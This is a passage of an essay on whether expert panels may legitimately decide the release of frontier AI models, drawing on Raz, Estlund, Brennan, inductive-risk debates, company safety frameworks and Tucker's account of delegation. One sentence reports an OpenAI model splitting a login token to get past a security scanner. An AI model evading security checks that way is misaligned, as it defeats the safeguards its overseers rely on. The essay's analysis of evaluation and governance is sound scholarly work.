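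Viehoff's other condition is harder to avoid. An expert can have authority over a whole political community only if most of its members choose that expert. A legislator who fears catastrophe and one who fears fraud may each have good reason to follow an expert, but it won't be the same expert.

People could instead agree to follow anyone with a certain title, much as a child obeys a parent without asking what makes parents reliable. Viehoff thinks this goes wrong in politics because once a title brings power and money, people will acquire it without the skill, and followers who never knew what skill it required won't notice. "Accredited AI evaluator" could easily become such a title. The danger is smaller if a legislature or court can withdraw the accreditation, since Viehoff's argument depends on nobody being able to correct the practice.

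Viehoff's argument is mainly about moral expertise, the ability to judge what we ought to do, all things considered. People can more easily agree on who the scientific experts are, although Viehoff notes that determined people can undermine this agreement, as climate change denial suggests. The argument therefore leaves a large role for experts who answer technical questions about a model, but a very small one for experts who claim to know, on everyone's behalf, whether it should be released.

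### Raz's service conception

Raz gives the most influential defence of authority based on better judgement, and it is more careful than the argument from expertise. *The Problem of Authority* asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". Raz's answer, the *service conception*, is that an authority must serve the people it binds by helping them do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out the conditions. A panel that can forbid a laboratory to release a model will serve as an example.

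The main condition is the *normal justification thesis*. The laboratory already has reasons that don't depend on the panel, such as not helping anyone to build a weapon. The panel has authority if the laboratory would act on those reasons better by trying to follow the panel's orders than by relying on its own judgement. Whether it would can vary by laboratory and by subject. A panel of security specialists might have authority over a careless start-up but not over a more careful rival, and on hacking but not on biology.

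Raz's *independence condition* requires that, on the question at hand, acting correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. It explains why an aunt has no authority over whom you marry, even if she would choose better than you. Raz has in mind people's freedom to shape their own lives. A company can claim some of this freedom in choosing what research to pursue, but hardly in deciding how much danger to impose on strangers.

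Under the *dependence thesis*, the panel must base its orders on reasons that already apply to the laboratory. It may forbid a release because the model would help criminals. If it forbids the release to protect a competitor, or to punish the laboratory's founder for a political donation, the order has no authority.

The last element is *pre-emption*. An order from a real authority replaces the reasons the authority was supposed to rely on, rather than being added to them. The laboratory can't weigh the panel's ban against the expected revenue and the benefits to patients, and then go ahead with the release. If it could, it would again be relying on its own judgement, which the panel was there to improve. The laboratory's scientists can still believe that the panel is wrong, and say so, but the laboratory has to obey the ban.

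Raz later added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby finds Raz unclear on whether they must also believe it. If belief is required, a laboratory could escape the panel's authority by refusing to be convinced. Viehoff avoids this result by requiring only that the laboratory could reliably recognise the authority if it tried.

### When the laboratory knows more than the panel

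The service conception seems to fail in the case that matters most here, because if authority goes to whoever knows more, the panel should obey the laboratory. The laboratory trained the model, has watched it work for months, and employs people who study it full time, while the panel has a few weeks and a file of documents.

But Raz's criterion is how well the laboratory would act, and knowledge is only part of that. A laboratory that has spent a fortune on a model will be tempted to read an ambiguous test result as good news. If its engineers correctly estimate the danger but its executives overrule them because a competitor is about to launch, the laboratory does worse than the panel despite knowing more. A panel whose members own no shares in the industry and expect no jobs from it can correct for these commercial pressures even if it understands the model less well, provided that the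 laboratory has to show it the evidence.

This argument depends on whether the panel can understand the evidence and is actually free from conflicts of interest. Its members may have interests of their own. For example, an official who will be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a useful model may forbid too much.

The panel might also coordinate rivals. Suppose three laboratories would all prefer to spend six more months on safeguards, but each expects the others to launch anyway. If one waits alone, it loses customers and the public is hardly any safer. Each therefore has a much stronger reason to wait with the others than to wait alone. A panel that binds all three lets them wait together, which they could not do without it, however much they knew.

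A panel doesn't need superior knowledge to coordinate. Expertise matters for choosing a sensible date, but in principle any body that the laboratories all expect each other to obey could set one. The panel therefore has this kind of authority only if it covers the laboratories that matter. If it binds two of the three and the third launches, the two that waited no longer have that reason to obey, unless the delay was worthwhile anyway.

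Estlund's theory offers the panel another source of authority. Estlund argues that you can come under someone's authority without agreeing to it, if it would have been wrong to refuse. If a friend who has helped you a great deal asks you to help clean a garage under their direction, and it would be wrong to say no, you are obliged to follow their directions even if you refuse. A laboratory might be in the same position if it turned down a fair, competent review that all its rivals had accepted. Estlund adds that this creates only a duty to comply. Whether anyone may force the laboratory to comply is a separate question, to which the acceptability requirement applies in full.

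If a laboratory were more reliable than the panel, unbiased, and had no rivals to coordinate with, Raz's theory would give the panel no authority over it. Some philosophers think this shows that the theory leaves something out. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis is the wrong test for a democratic government. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that sound outcomes can't fully explain why democratic decisions bind us. On their view, the laboratory might still have to obey a panel set up by a democratic legislature. That seems right to me, though only part of my reason concerns outcomes: every laboratory will believe it is the exception, so a rule that exempts any laboratory sure of being right would exempt them all.

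Raz's theory also covers only the panel's decisions to forbid a release, not its decisions to permit one. A ban is an order to the laboratory, so we can ask whether obeying it helps the laboratory act on the reasons it already has. Permission orders nobody to do anything, but it exposes everyone outside the laboratory to a risk. Even if the permission helps the laboratory act well, outsiders may still question whether the panel had the right to accept that risk for them.

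### Brennan's case for competent rule

The political philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy while trying to avoid the expert/boss fallacy. His *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) starts with what incompetent people may not do. It describes three juries that each convict a defendant. One paid no attention to the trial, another relied on a conspiracy theory, and the third convicted because the defendant was a Muslim. Brennan thinks nobody has a duty to respect these verdicts, even if the defendant is guilty.

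Brennan derives a *competence principle* from this, under which it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to change their prospects significantly, through forced decisions that are made incompetently or by incompetent people. The principle applies to each decision separately, so a jury can't defend a careless verdict by pointing to the many other cases it has judged well. Since voters also impose high-stakes decisions on others, Brennan would restrict the vote to citizens who can show enough political competence.

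In a comment on Econlib (2011), an economics site, Brennan explains how this answers Estlund. Estlund criticizes an "authority tenet", under which expertise is a reason to give someone power. Brennan relies instead on an "anti-authority tenet", under which incompetence is a reason not to make others submit to someone's power. This avoids the fallacy, but as Brennan acknowledges, the anti-authority tenet doesn't by itself give power to anyone. It therefore can't determine which of the fit candidates should have power.

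Applied to AI, the principle is useful for criticizing legislatures and companies as well as the public. It counts against a legislature that votes on a release along party lines without reading the evidence, and just as strongly against a company that approves a model based on a test that nobody has shown to work. Brennan compares incompetent juries to a doctor who picks a drug by asking a witch doctor to read letters floating in soup. The doctor has wronged the patient even if the drug turns out to be the right one. An expert panel that presents a guessed number as a risk estimate would act no better than that doctor.

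Brennan's argument for epistocracy is that the knowledgeable would probably govern better. In a 2016 post for The Page 99 Test, a books blog, Brennan calls the choice between democracy and epistocracy "purely instrumental" and lists expert panels that can veto democratic legislation as one possible form of epistocracy. Brennan is more cautious on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, arguing that we should adopt epistocracy if some realistic version turns out to perform better, that there are good grounds to presume one would, and that either system is acceptable if they perform equally well. Brennan admits that this involves speculation, because nobody has tried the most promising forms.

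A release panel with a veto would be a small-scale version of Brennan's proposal, but easier to defend because its task is narrower. We can check whether panel members understand computer security much more easily than whether voters understand politics. Even so, Brennan concedes that epistocracy seems to violate Estlund's acceptability requirement, and argues only that incompetent democracy is the greater injustice. With AI, we can avoid both injustices by having a legislature set the limits and competent people apply them, which would satisfy the competence principle without taking away anyone's vote.

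### Equality and diverse groups

Thomas Christiano objects to rule by the knowledgeable even if it would produce good policies. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), he bases democratic authority on *public equality*, the principle that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. A wise panel that gave everyone's interests the same weight in private would not meet this standard, because people outside the panel could not see that it did so.

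A panel might permit a model that will speed up drug research but make fraud against pensioners easier. Its members may have weighed the pensioners' losses fairly, but if they all come from laboratories and universities and met in secret under rules they wrote themselves, a pensioner cannot tell whether they were fair or indifferent. This is a reason to oppose final, unaccountable expert power in general, but a much weaker reason to oppose a panel that works under a law on which the pensioner had an equal vote, especially if the panel publishes how it treated each group's interests.

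Hélène Landemore argues, in Rost's summary, that a group of people who think in different ways can outperform individual experts, however capable, by deliberating together. If so, someone who cares only about getting the right answer should often prefer a diverse group to the most knowledgeable individual.

An older argument for the wisdom of crowds relies on numbers alone. In 1785 the mathematician Condorcet proved that if voters choose independently between two options, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. If 1,000 people are each right 51% of the time, their majority is right only about 74% of the time, although Estlund, who gives this example, calls its success almost certain. Reaching 98% takes some 10,000 people. Estlund's reasons for distrusting the theorem are still sound. Many political choices have more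 than two options, and people who share a prejudice can be right less than half the time, in which case adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right.

The warning about shared prejudice also applies to experts. Ten specialists who trained in the same few laboratories may overlook the same problems, in which case their agreement is weak evidence. Landemore's argument supports adding people who would notice different things, such as a hospital manager who knows that the backup system hasn't worked for years.

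Landemore's argument doesn't support putting every question to a diverse group. Ten thoughtful people with varied backgrounds can't work out by discussion whether a model can exploit a flaw in an operating system; someone has to test it. Diversity helps most when the relevant knowledge is spread across many people, as it is for a release decision as a whole. So the argument is a good reason to doubt a narrow panel's overall verdict but not its technical findings. Rost adds that the argument may not apply to an AI system whose abilities differ in kind from those of any human group, which is part of the separate question of when to defer to AI.

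### Which powers experts can hold

Estlund and Christiano give good reasons to reject permanent rule by experts, however competent they are. Viehoff shows that expertise alone doesn't oblige a whole society to obey. None of them shows that experts should hold no power. Viehoff explains why by distinguishing the claim that people must obey someone because that person is an expert from the claim that an expert should fill an office people already have reason to obey.

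Viehoff rejects the idea that experts are entitled to such an office. Even if they deserve recognition, it could be a prize or "a framed note of congratulations". But whoever appoints people to the office still has some reason to choose reliable ones. If everyone will follow whoever chairs the panel, they are better off with a good chair than a bad one, even if most of them can't tell the difference. The people making the appointment need to be able to tell, which is much easier to achieve than agreement among the whole public.

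Viehoff gives an example of limited authority. If citizens have a democratically imposed duty to minimise the spread of a disease, and can best do so by following the government's chief scientist, the scientist may have authority over how they do it. The scientist didn't decide that the disease was worth fighting, or what people should give up to fight it. Similarly, a legislature could forbid the release of any model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, and let a panel of biologists decide which models do. The panel's rulings could bind a laboratory that disagreed. The panel would exceed its authority if it permitted such models because it thought their medical benefits were worth the danger.

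Urgency might justify giving experts wider power for a short time, as with the engineers who locked a model's weights. A panel's temporary order to shut down a model takes little power from the legislature, which can review the order the following week, but permission to release an open model is final. The case for letting experts act alone is therefore stronger for temporary stops than for irreversible approvals, although long or repeated stops also have drawbacks, and the public should have a say in them.

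The rules for choosing experts should also allow for error and change. Viehoff warns that people who design institutions may be poor judges of reliability, and that the virtues an office needs can change over the decades. With AI, they can change in a few years. A law that reserved every seat for people who knew how to test chatbots would have become outdated once models began to work as agents. Short terms, and qualifications that the legislature can revise, would reduce this risk.

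Viehoff also suggests, more tentatively, that when reliability conflicts with the equality that gives an office its authority, equality should generally take priority. Suppose a legislature could make a panel slightly more accurate by making its members impossible to remove. On this view, it should usually decline, because the power to dismiss the panel is part of what gives the laboratories and the public a reason to accept its rulings.

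## Which parts of a release decision are value judgements

A legislature might let biologists decide which models help people make weapons, but not whether the medical benefits justify the danger. This assumes that the technical part of a release decision can be separated from the rest. The whole decision can't be technical, however much testing is done, because test results don't determine what anyone should do about them. It is harder to say whether the testing itself is free of value judgements, and philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1940s.

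### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that accepting a hypothesis involves a moral judgement, even for a scientist with no prejudices or financial interests. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison, but we can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*, so this is called the argument from inductive risk.

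Suppose testers try 300 times to get a model to help with a biological weapon, and it refuses every time. A model that complied on 1% of attempts would still have about a 5% chance of producing that result. That chance is probably acceptable if the worst a failure could do is embarrass the company, but not if a single failure could help someone start an epidemic. The testers can run more attempts, but they have to stop at some point, and they can't choose that point sensibly without considering how much harm a mistake could do.

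Rudner thought this argument was much stronger than the common complaint that scientists are biased. A laboratory can reduce bias, for instance by not telling graders which company's model they are grading, but it still has to decide how much evidence to require.

The argument is that values affect how much evidence scientists should demand. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, stresses that wanting something to be true is still no reason to think that it is. Values also matter less as the uncertainty shrinks, so if a model plainly can't write working code, nobody needs to weigh the harm its cyberattacks might cause.

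### Reporting a probability instead

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey agreed that scientists can't accept hypotheses without making value judgements, and concluded that they shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, proposes that they report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. For example, a batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for a pet monkey but not for a child. A laboratory that declares the batch safe or unsafe will mislead either the vet or the doctor, whereas giving them both the same probability lets each make their own decision.

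Evaluators of AI could do the same. If they report a 2% chance that a model's safeguards have a serious flaw, an official might allow a small preview that the company can shut off within minutes, but forbid it to publish the weights.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He seems right, because you can be fairly confident that it will rain without first accepting a theory about your own confidence.

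Jeffrey admitted that the proposal had other difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence gives a hypothesis its probability. Many statisticians of the time thought that often no numerical probability could be justified. This is a serious problem for estimating the probability of AI catastrophes, which have too little history for anyone to calculate a rate.

Douglas objects that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, so scientists are responsible for the foreseeable results of their errors. This is a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't refute Jeffrey, because an evaluator who reports a 2% chance of disaster hasn't told anyone that the model is safe. Douglas's better objection is that scientists make value-laden choices before they have a probability to report. Even if they didn't, somebody would still have to turn the probability into a decision.

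### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a panel must release or withhold a model that is either dangerous or safe. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous. Let L be the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and H the loss from withholding a safe one, each compared with making the right choice. The expected loss is then p × L if the panel releases the model and (1 − p) × H if it withholds it.

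Jeffrey uses the standard rule that a rational person chooses the option with the best expected result. Under this rule, the panel should withhold the model if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as:

**p > H / (H + L)**

The panel's threshold is 1% if it thinks L is 99 times as large as H, and 10% if it thinks L is only 9 times as large.

Two panels can study the same model, agree that there is a 3% chance that it is dangerous, and still reach different decisions without either making a mistake about the science or the arithmetic. Counting H as 1, the expected loss from withholding the model is 0.97 for both panels. For the panel with the 1% threshold, the expected loss from release is 2.97, so it withholds the model. The panel with the 10% threshold releases it, because its expected loss from release is only 0.27.

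Further tests could bring the panels into agreement by moving the estimated probability that the model is dangerous below 1% or above 10%. Between those figures, testing the model can't settle which panel is right. At 3%, the panels disagree about whether releasing a dangerous model is more than about 32 times as bad as withholding a safe one.

Experts can help with part of that question too. Security engineers can estimate how many hospitals an attack would close, and medical researchers can estimate how much a delay would slow the search for new drugs. But they have no special ability to say how many delayed cures are as bad as one death in an attack. The formula also adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. Two releases could have the same L even if one harmed the model's paying users and the other harmed people who don't use it.

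The panel also has to decide how cautious to be. Jeffrey discusses *minimax*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A panel that followed it would withhold the model whenever L was larger than H, even if the chance of danger was one in a billion. Jeffrey considered minimax too pessimistic as a general rule, but thought extreme caution was sometimes wise and that nobody had explained when.

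### The value choices in company frameworks

AI companies don't publish values for L and H, but they can't write a safety framework without making similar choices. The first choice is which harms to count. OpenAI's $1 billion threshold for damage applies to a single incident, so a million small frauds could cost people as much without meeting it. Anthropic's policy concerns "the most severe potential harms", such as threats to humanity's existence, and its first risk report under the current version covers "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The company handles other harms through separate policies. There is a good case for this focus, because a report that tried to cover every harm might not examine any of them properly. But it means that a finding of low risk doesn't cover harms such as fraud.

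Companies also decide whether to judge the risk from their own model alone or compare it with what rivals are doing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy was meant to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic drops its commitment to reach an acceptable level of risk regardless of what other developers do. It now explains in its risk reports whether it believes the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks.

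Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become more dangerous. Evidence about competitors could support or undermine this factual claim. But the argument also relies on a moral claim, that a company may expose people to a risk because someone else would otherwise expose them to a larger one. You can accept the factual claim and still reject the moral one. For example, many chemists would refuse to make a nerve agent even if they knew a less careful chemist would make it instead.

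Weighing risks against benefits also raises a question of fairness, because the people who gain from a release may not be the ones it endangers. A company that compares only total risk with total benefit has decided that this distribution doesn't matter, or that the benefits will spread widely enough.

Someone has to decide what counts as a low risk. OpenAI won't deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but its framework gives no probability for them. Anthropic has described the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, and the evaluation group METR tentatively agreed after reviewing its report. Two readers could both accept that conclusion, one thinking 0.1% is low and the other 3%, and still disagree about whether to release the next model.

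### Who sets the threshold

At OpenAI, senior staff such as the general counsel and the head of preparedness can propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The legal department oversees the process, and important changes go to the board's safety committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish company for oversight. OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days of a change, so the public may learn of the change only after it is made.

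Anthropic has given outsiders a little more influence over how its safety arguments are checked. It says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers. Anthropic currently judges its own arguments, but it thinks that ultimately third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

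*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for criteria for accepting risk, with a safety margin. But developers decide most of what those criteria contain. OpenAI, for example, refers to "acceptable levels" without defining them.

Companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, instead of risk thresholds, which limit how likely it is to cause harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that some developers treat a capability threshold as a reason to stop, and others as a reason to add safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger safeguards for releasing Astra, the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. That threshold concerns a factual question, whether Astra can break into well-protected systems. Crossing it didn't settle whether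 the public should accept the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, which is a value judgement.

In nuclear power and aviation, public bodies set numerical safety targets. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created, adopted safety goals in 1986. One was that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that people living nearby already face from other accidents. American and European aviation regulators require manufacturers to show that any failure likely to destroy an airliner is extremely improbable, which their guidance defines as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. The manufacturer's engineers do most of the calculations, but the regulators choose the target.

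It would be difficult to copy this for AI, because if a regulator set a limit of one in a million, no laboratory could show that its model met it. Aircraft engineers have decades of data on how often parts fail. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can easily become as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity appear as models become more capable.

Public standards can also be slow to change. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air. In that time, the agency processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. An AI regulator that worked at this speed would still be discussing a model long after its developer had replaced it. The regulator would do better to set a limit on harm that applies to every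 model, and set out the tests in procedures that it can update quickly.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that risk thresholds express how much danger a society will tolerate, and that AI companies and safety organisations have subverted democratic processes by taking over decisions about those thresholds. Their main concern is that talk of an arms race has lowered safety standards for military AI. "Taking over" is a little unfair to companies that had to choose a standard when legislatures hadn't set one, but it is a reasonable description if the companies keep that power, or agree on a standard among themselves and treat the matter as closed.

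That possibility became more concrete on November 30, 2026, when OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. They want AI laboratories to agree on the limits and require safeguards before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build". Deciding how capable AI should become is such a choice, which is a good reason not to leave it to the laboratories.

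### Values laundering

An AI system that helps with these decisions could make the value choices harder to see. Suppose an agency gives a system all the evidence about a new biology model, the system rates the remaining risk as acceptable, and the agency announces this as a technical finding. The system must have weighed possible deaths against possible cures. An engineer may have set this weighting in a prompt, or the system may have picked it up in training without anyone knowing what it is.

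Caputo calls this *values laundering*, which hides normative choices "behind a veneer of algorithmic neutrality". Caputo is most concerned about decisions that depend on contested values, such as how to balance drug safety against patients' access to drugs. AI has a larger role in routine cases, where officials apply fixed criteria, and in technical rule-making, where it can make a complicated record easier to understand. A release decision can include all three kinds of work. An AI system could check whether a developer ran every required test and summarise the results without deciding whether the danger is worth accepting.

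Human experts can also present value judgements as scientific findings. A panel that announces that "the science shows" a model is ready for release has hidden a choice about L and H just as effectively. Caputo notes that scholars have made this criticism of scientific advisers. AI may make the problem worse because a computer's answer looks more impartial, and because a single system could repeat a hidden choice in hundreds of decisions.

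Even if the value weights were published, people could still ask who had the right to choose them. Caputo therefore proposes that in such cases AI should clarify the choice and leave it to democratic institutions. The system could report a 3% chance of danger and describe who would gain and lose, without recommending a release. It could also explain that withholding the model makes sense only if a dangerous release would be more than 32 times as bad as a needless delay. Legislators could debate that comparison even if they couldn't evaluate a hacking test.

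Caputo acknowledges the risk that the system's descriptions of the options will steer people. A summary that opens with a child waiting for a cure will probably lead to different decisions from one that opens with a hospital under attack. Officials could reduce this risk by letting supporters and opponents of the release each write a summary from the same evidence.

### Dividing the work between public bodies and experts

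An authorised body could set the risk threshold, perhaps after asking citizens how much risk they will accept, and experts could estimate whether a model exceeds it. Douglas's dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), describes a similar split as the traditional view of risk regulation, and argues that the experts' part also involves value judgements.

The main example is dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they fed it to rats for two years and then checked slides of the rats' livers for tumours. A pathologist re-examined the slides for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more re-examined them in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three examinations produced different tumour counts. By 1990 pathologists had a new classification system meant to make the slides easier to read, but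 the seven still disagreed and settled doubtful cases by majority vote.

This doesn't show that anyone was dishonest, because some growths were ambiguous and a pathologist had to put them in one category or the other. Calling every doubtful growth harmless risks weak regulation and more illness, while calling them all cancerous risks needless costs for industry. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 examination. Hiding which rats had received dioxin wouldn't have solved the problem, because the livers of rats on higher doses were visibly damaged.

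The experts also had to decide what the results meant for smaller doses. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in cancer, which could mean that small amounts are safe. But with only 50 female rats at each dose, the study couldn't have detected one extra cancer per hundred animals. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't, such as the United States. So even if two governments had agreed on how much cancer risk to accept, their experts' assumptions could have led them to very different limits.

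Jeffrey's defenders could reply that a pathologist doesn't have to classify a doubtful growth, but can give it a 60% chance of being cancerous and carry that uncertainty through to the final estimate. Experts should do this when they can. But they can't attach a probability to every choice they make, and they still have to decide which possibilities are worth investigating.

AI evaluators face similar choices, such as how hard to look for a dangerous ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. Evaluators who had stopped after the first test would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

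Evaluators also need a baseline to compare a model with. For known biological weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with the best AI models of 2023. If evaluators instead compared each model with the one before it, small increases in danger could add up to a large one over many releases without any single release exceeding the threshold.

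Graders also have to classify ambiguous behaviour. When OpenAI's long-running model split a login token in two to get past a scanner, a grader could have called this an attempt to evade security or a clumsy way of finishing a task. A grader who worries more about missing a dangerous model will choose the first description more often.

The authorised body can make some of these choices itself. It could set the year used for comparison, say how graders should treat doubtful cases, and require a safety margin. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises setting conservative thresholds because risk estimates are so uncertain, and leaving a margin, especially for open-weight models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers often leave out the margins that regulatory documents call for.

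If the legislature and the experts each add a safety margin, the limit can end up stricter than anyone chose. Suppose a legislature is willing to accept a 4% risk but sets the limit at 2% to be safe. If the experts then double their estimates, also to be safe, they will reject a model whose risk they actually estimate at just over 1%. The effective limit is then a quarter of the risk the legislature was willing to accept. Experts should therefore report their best estimate and how uncertain it is, and let the legislature decide how much caution to add.

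No legislature can foresee every choice that evaluators will face. When an important one comes up, the evaluators can work out the result under each reasonable assumption. If the model is below the threshold under all of them, the choice makes no difference. If it is below the threshold under some and above it under others, and the evidence can't show which assumption is right, the evaluators should send the question back to the body that set the threshold.

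## Expert panels and the public bodies that appoint them

An expert panel can get from a public body the authority that knowledge alone doesn't give it. In *delegation*, an elected or otherwise authorised body transfers a decision to another body on stated terms. If five biologists ruled that a laboratory's model was too helpful to weapon-makers, and the laboratory asked why it should obey them, they could point to the agency that appointed them, and the agency could point to a law passed by elected representatives.

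An expert panel created by law has only the authority the legislature gave it. If that authority doesn't cover job losses, the panel can't block a model for putting translators out of work. A company can also delegate power to a panel, but only power the company already has. OpenAI could let a panel veto OpenAI's releases, but it couldn't give the panel a say over Anthropic's releases or the right to accept dangers on the public's behalf.

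### Tucker's conditions for delegation

Politicians can usually overrule an agency, replace its head or cut its budget. They can't do these things to an *independent agency*, at least not from day to day, so giving it power needs a stronger justification. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote *Unelected Power* (2018) about when giving power to independent agencies is justified.

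In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker argues that expertise isn't a good enough reason to let experts decide, because they can publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. The better reason is that politicians find some promises hard to keep. A government that has promised low inflation will be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. Businesses expect this and raise prices in advance, and workers demand higher wages, so the promise fails even if the government means it. Central bankers don't face elections, and their reputations depend on keeping inflation low, so people are more likely to believe them.

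Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the seven conditions from Tucker's book that he thinks an independent agency's task should meet after wide public debate. Monetary policy is the standard example of a task that meets them.

| Condition | Monetary policy | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The goal can be specified | Mostly, as an inflation target | Only for a few narrow dangers |
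| Public preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Yes | Yes for mass-casualty attacks, no for the pace of AI development |
| Politicians have trouble committing to a policy | Yes | Yes |
| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge them | Mostly, for ordinary interest-rate changes | Partly for tests of hacking, not yet for loss of control |
| The agency makes no big choices about values, distribution or political power | Mostly | Only if the legislature sets the risk threshold |
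| The legislature can oversee the agency | Yes | With difficulty, because much of the evidence is secret |
| Public esteem can hold officials to the goal | Yes | Unknown |

Frontier AI meets the commitment condition best. A government might promise to hold back any model that could help someone attack a power grid, then give in when the first such model belongs to a popular national company. Companies also find such promises hard to keep. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* quotes Anthropic's chief scientist as saying that the company dropped its promise to pause because unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

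A central bank controls its own currency, whereas a national AI agency can't stop a foreign laboratory from releasing a model. A government that relaxes its rules after a foreign release may be responding sensibly to new facts rather than breaking its word. The legislature would have to say in advance which facts would justify changing the rules.

Whether AI meets the first two conditions depends on how broad the agency's task is. Tucker (2023), in *Unelected Power*, a set of slides named after the book, contrasts financial stability with environmental policy, where the public is too divided over the goal to leave it to an insulated agency. Preventing mass-casualty attacks resembles financial stability, since almost everyone wants to prevent them. Deciding how fast AI should develop is closer to environmental policy.

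An AI agency would be harder to oversee than a central bank controlling inflation, which statisticians measure every month. The agency could do its job badly for years before a disaster exposed it, or do it well and get no credit. Money and Banking describes a similar problem with the Federal Reserve's work to prevent financial crises, where much of the evidence concerns particular banks and is confidential. It still finds the case for independence in that work compelling, because politicians have trouble committing to a policy. This crisis-prevention work is probably the closest precedent for an independent AI agency, and a more encouraging one than setting interest rates.

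Even monetary policy doesn't fully meet the conditions, since Congress gave the Fed several goals without ranking them. *Unelected Power* (2018), The American Interest's review of Tucker's book, reports that he admits agencies almost never have a clearly specified goal and doesn't insist that they meet the conditions perfectly. The slides separate legitimacy problems that a legislature could fix from those it couldn't. With AI, a legislature could define the goal more clearly and pay for better tests. But it can't turn the choice of how much danger the public should accept into a technical one, so an independent body should only apply that choice to particular models.

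In the United States, Congress may not be able to create such a body. Tucker thinks agency heads need job security, but in *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026) the Supreme Court ruled against laws that protect the heads of "independent" executive agencies from dismissal. In *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, Somin (2026) raises the possibility that the agencies themselves are now illegal. At the least, a president could probably dismiss an AI regulator who refused to clear a favoured company's model.

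### Limits on giving public power to private bodies

A legislature might prefer to use a private panel, which can hire faster and pay more, but American courts limit how much government power such a panel can have. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two coal cases. In 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the largest coal producers and their workers could set wages and hours for smaller competitors. Four years later, it let boards of producers propose minimum prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. A law that let OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write binding release rules for start-ups would resemble the one the Court struck down. The law would be much more likely to survive in court if the companies only drafted rules for an agency to revise.

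A 2025 Supreme Court case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, shows how little a public body may have to supervise its private advisers. The Federal Communications Commission relies on a private company's estimates to set a charge on telecoms firms. Challengers said the commission rubber-stamps the company's work, but the Court replied that the company's recommendations can't take effect without the commission's approval, "regardless of how freely given". SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* records the vote as 6–3. So a private panel could probably do nearly all the work of reviewing a model if an official signed the decision. This might satisfy a court, but if the official never read the file, nobody accountable to the public would have judged the model.

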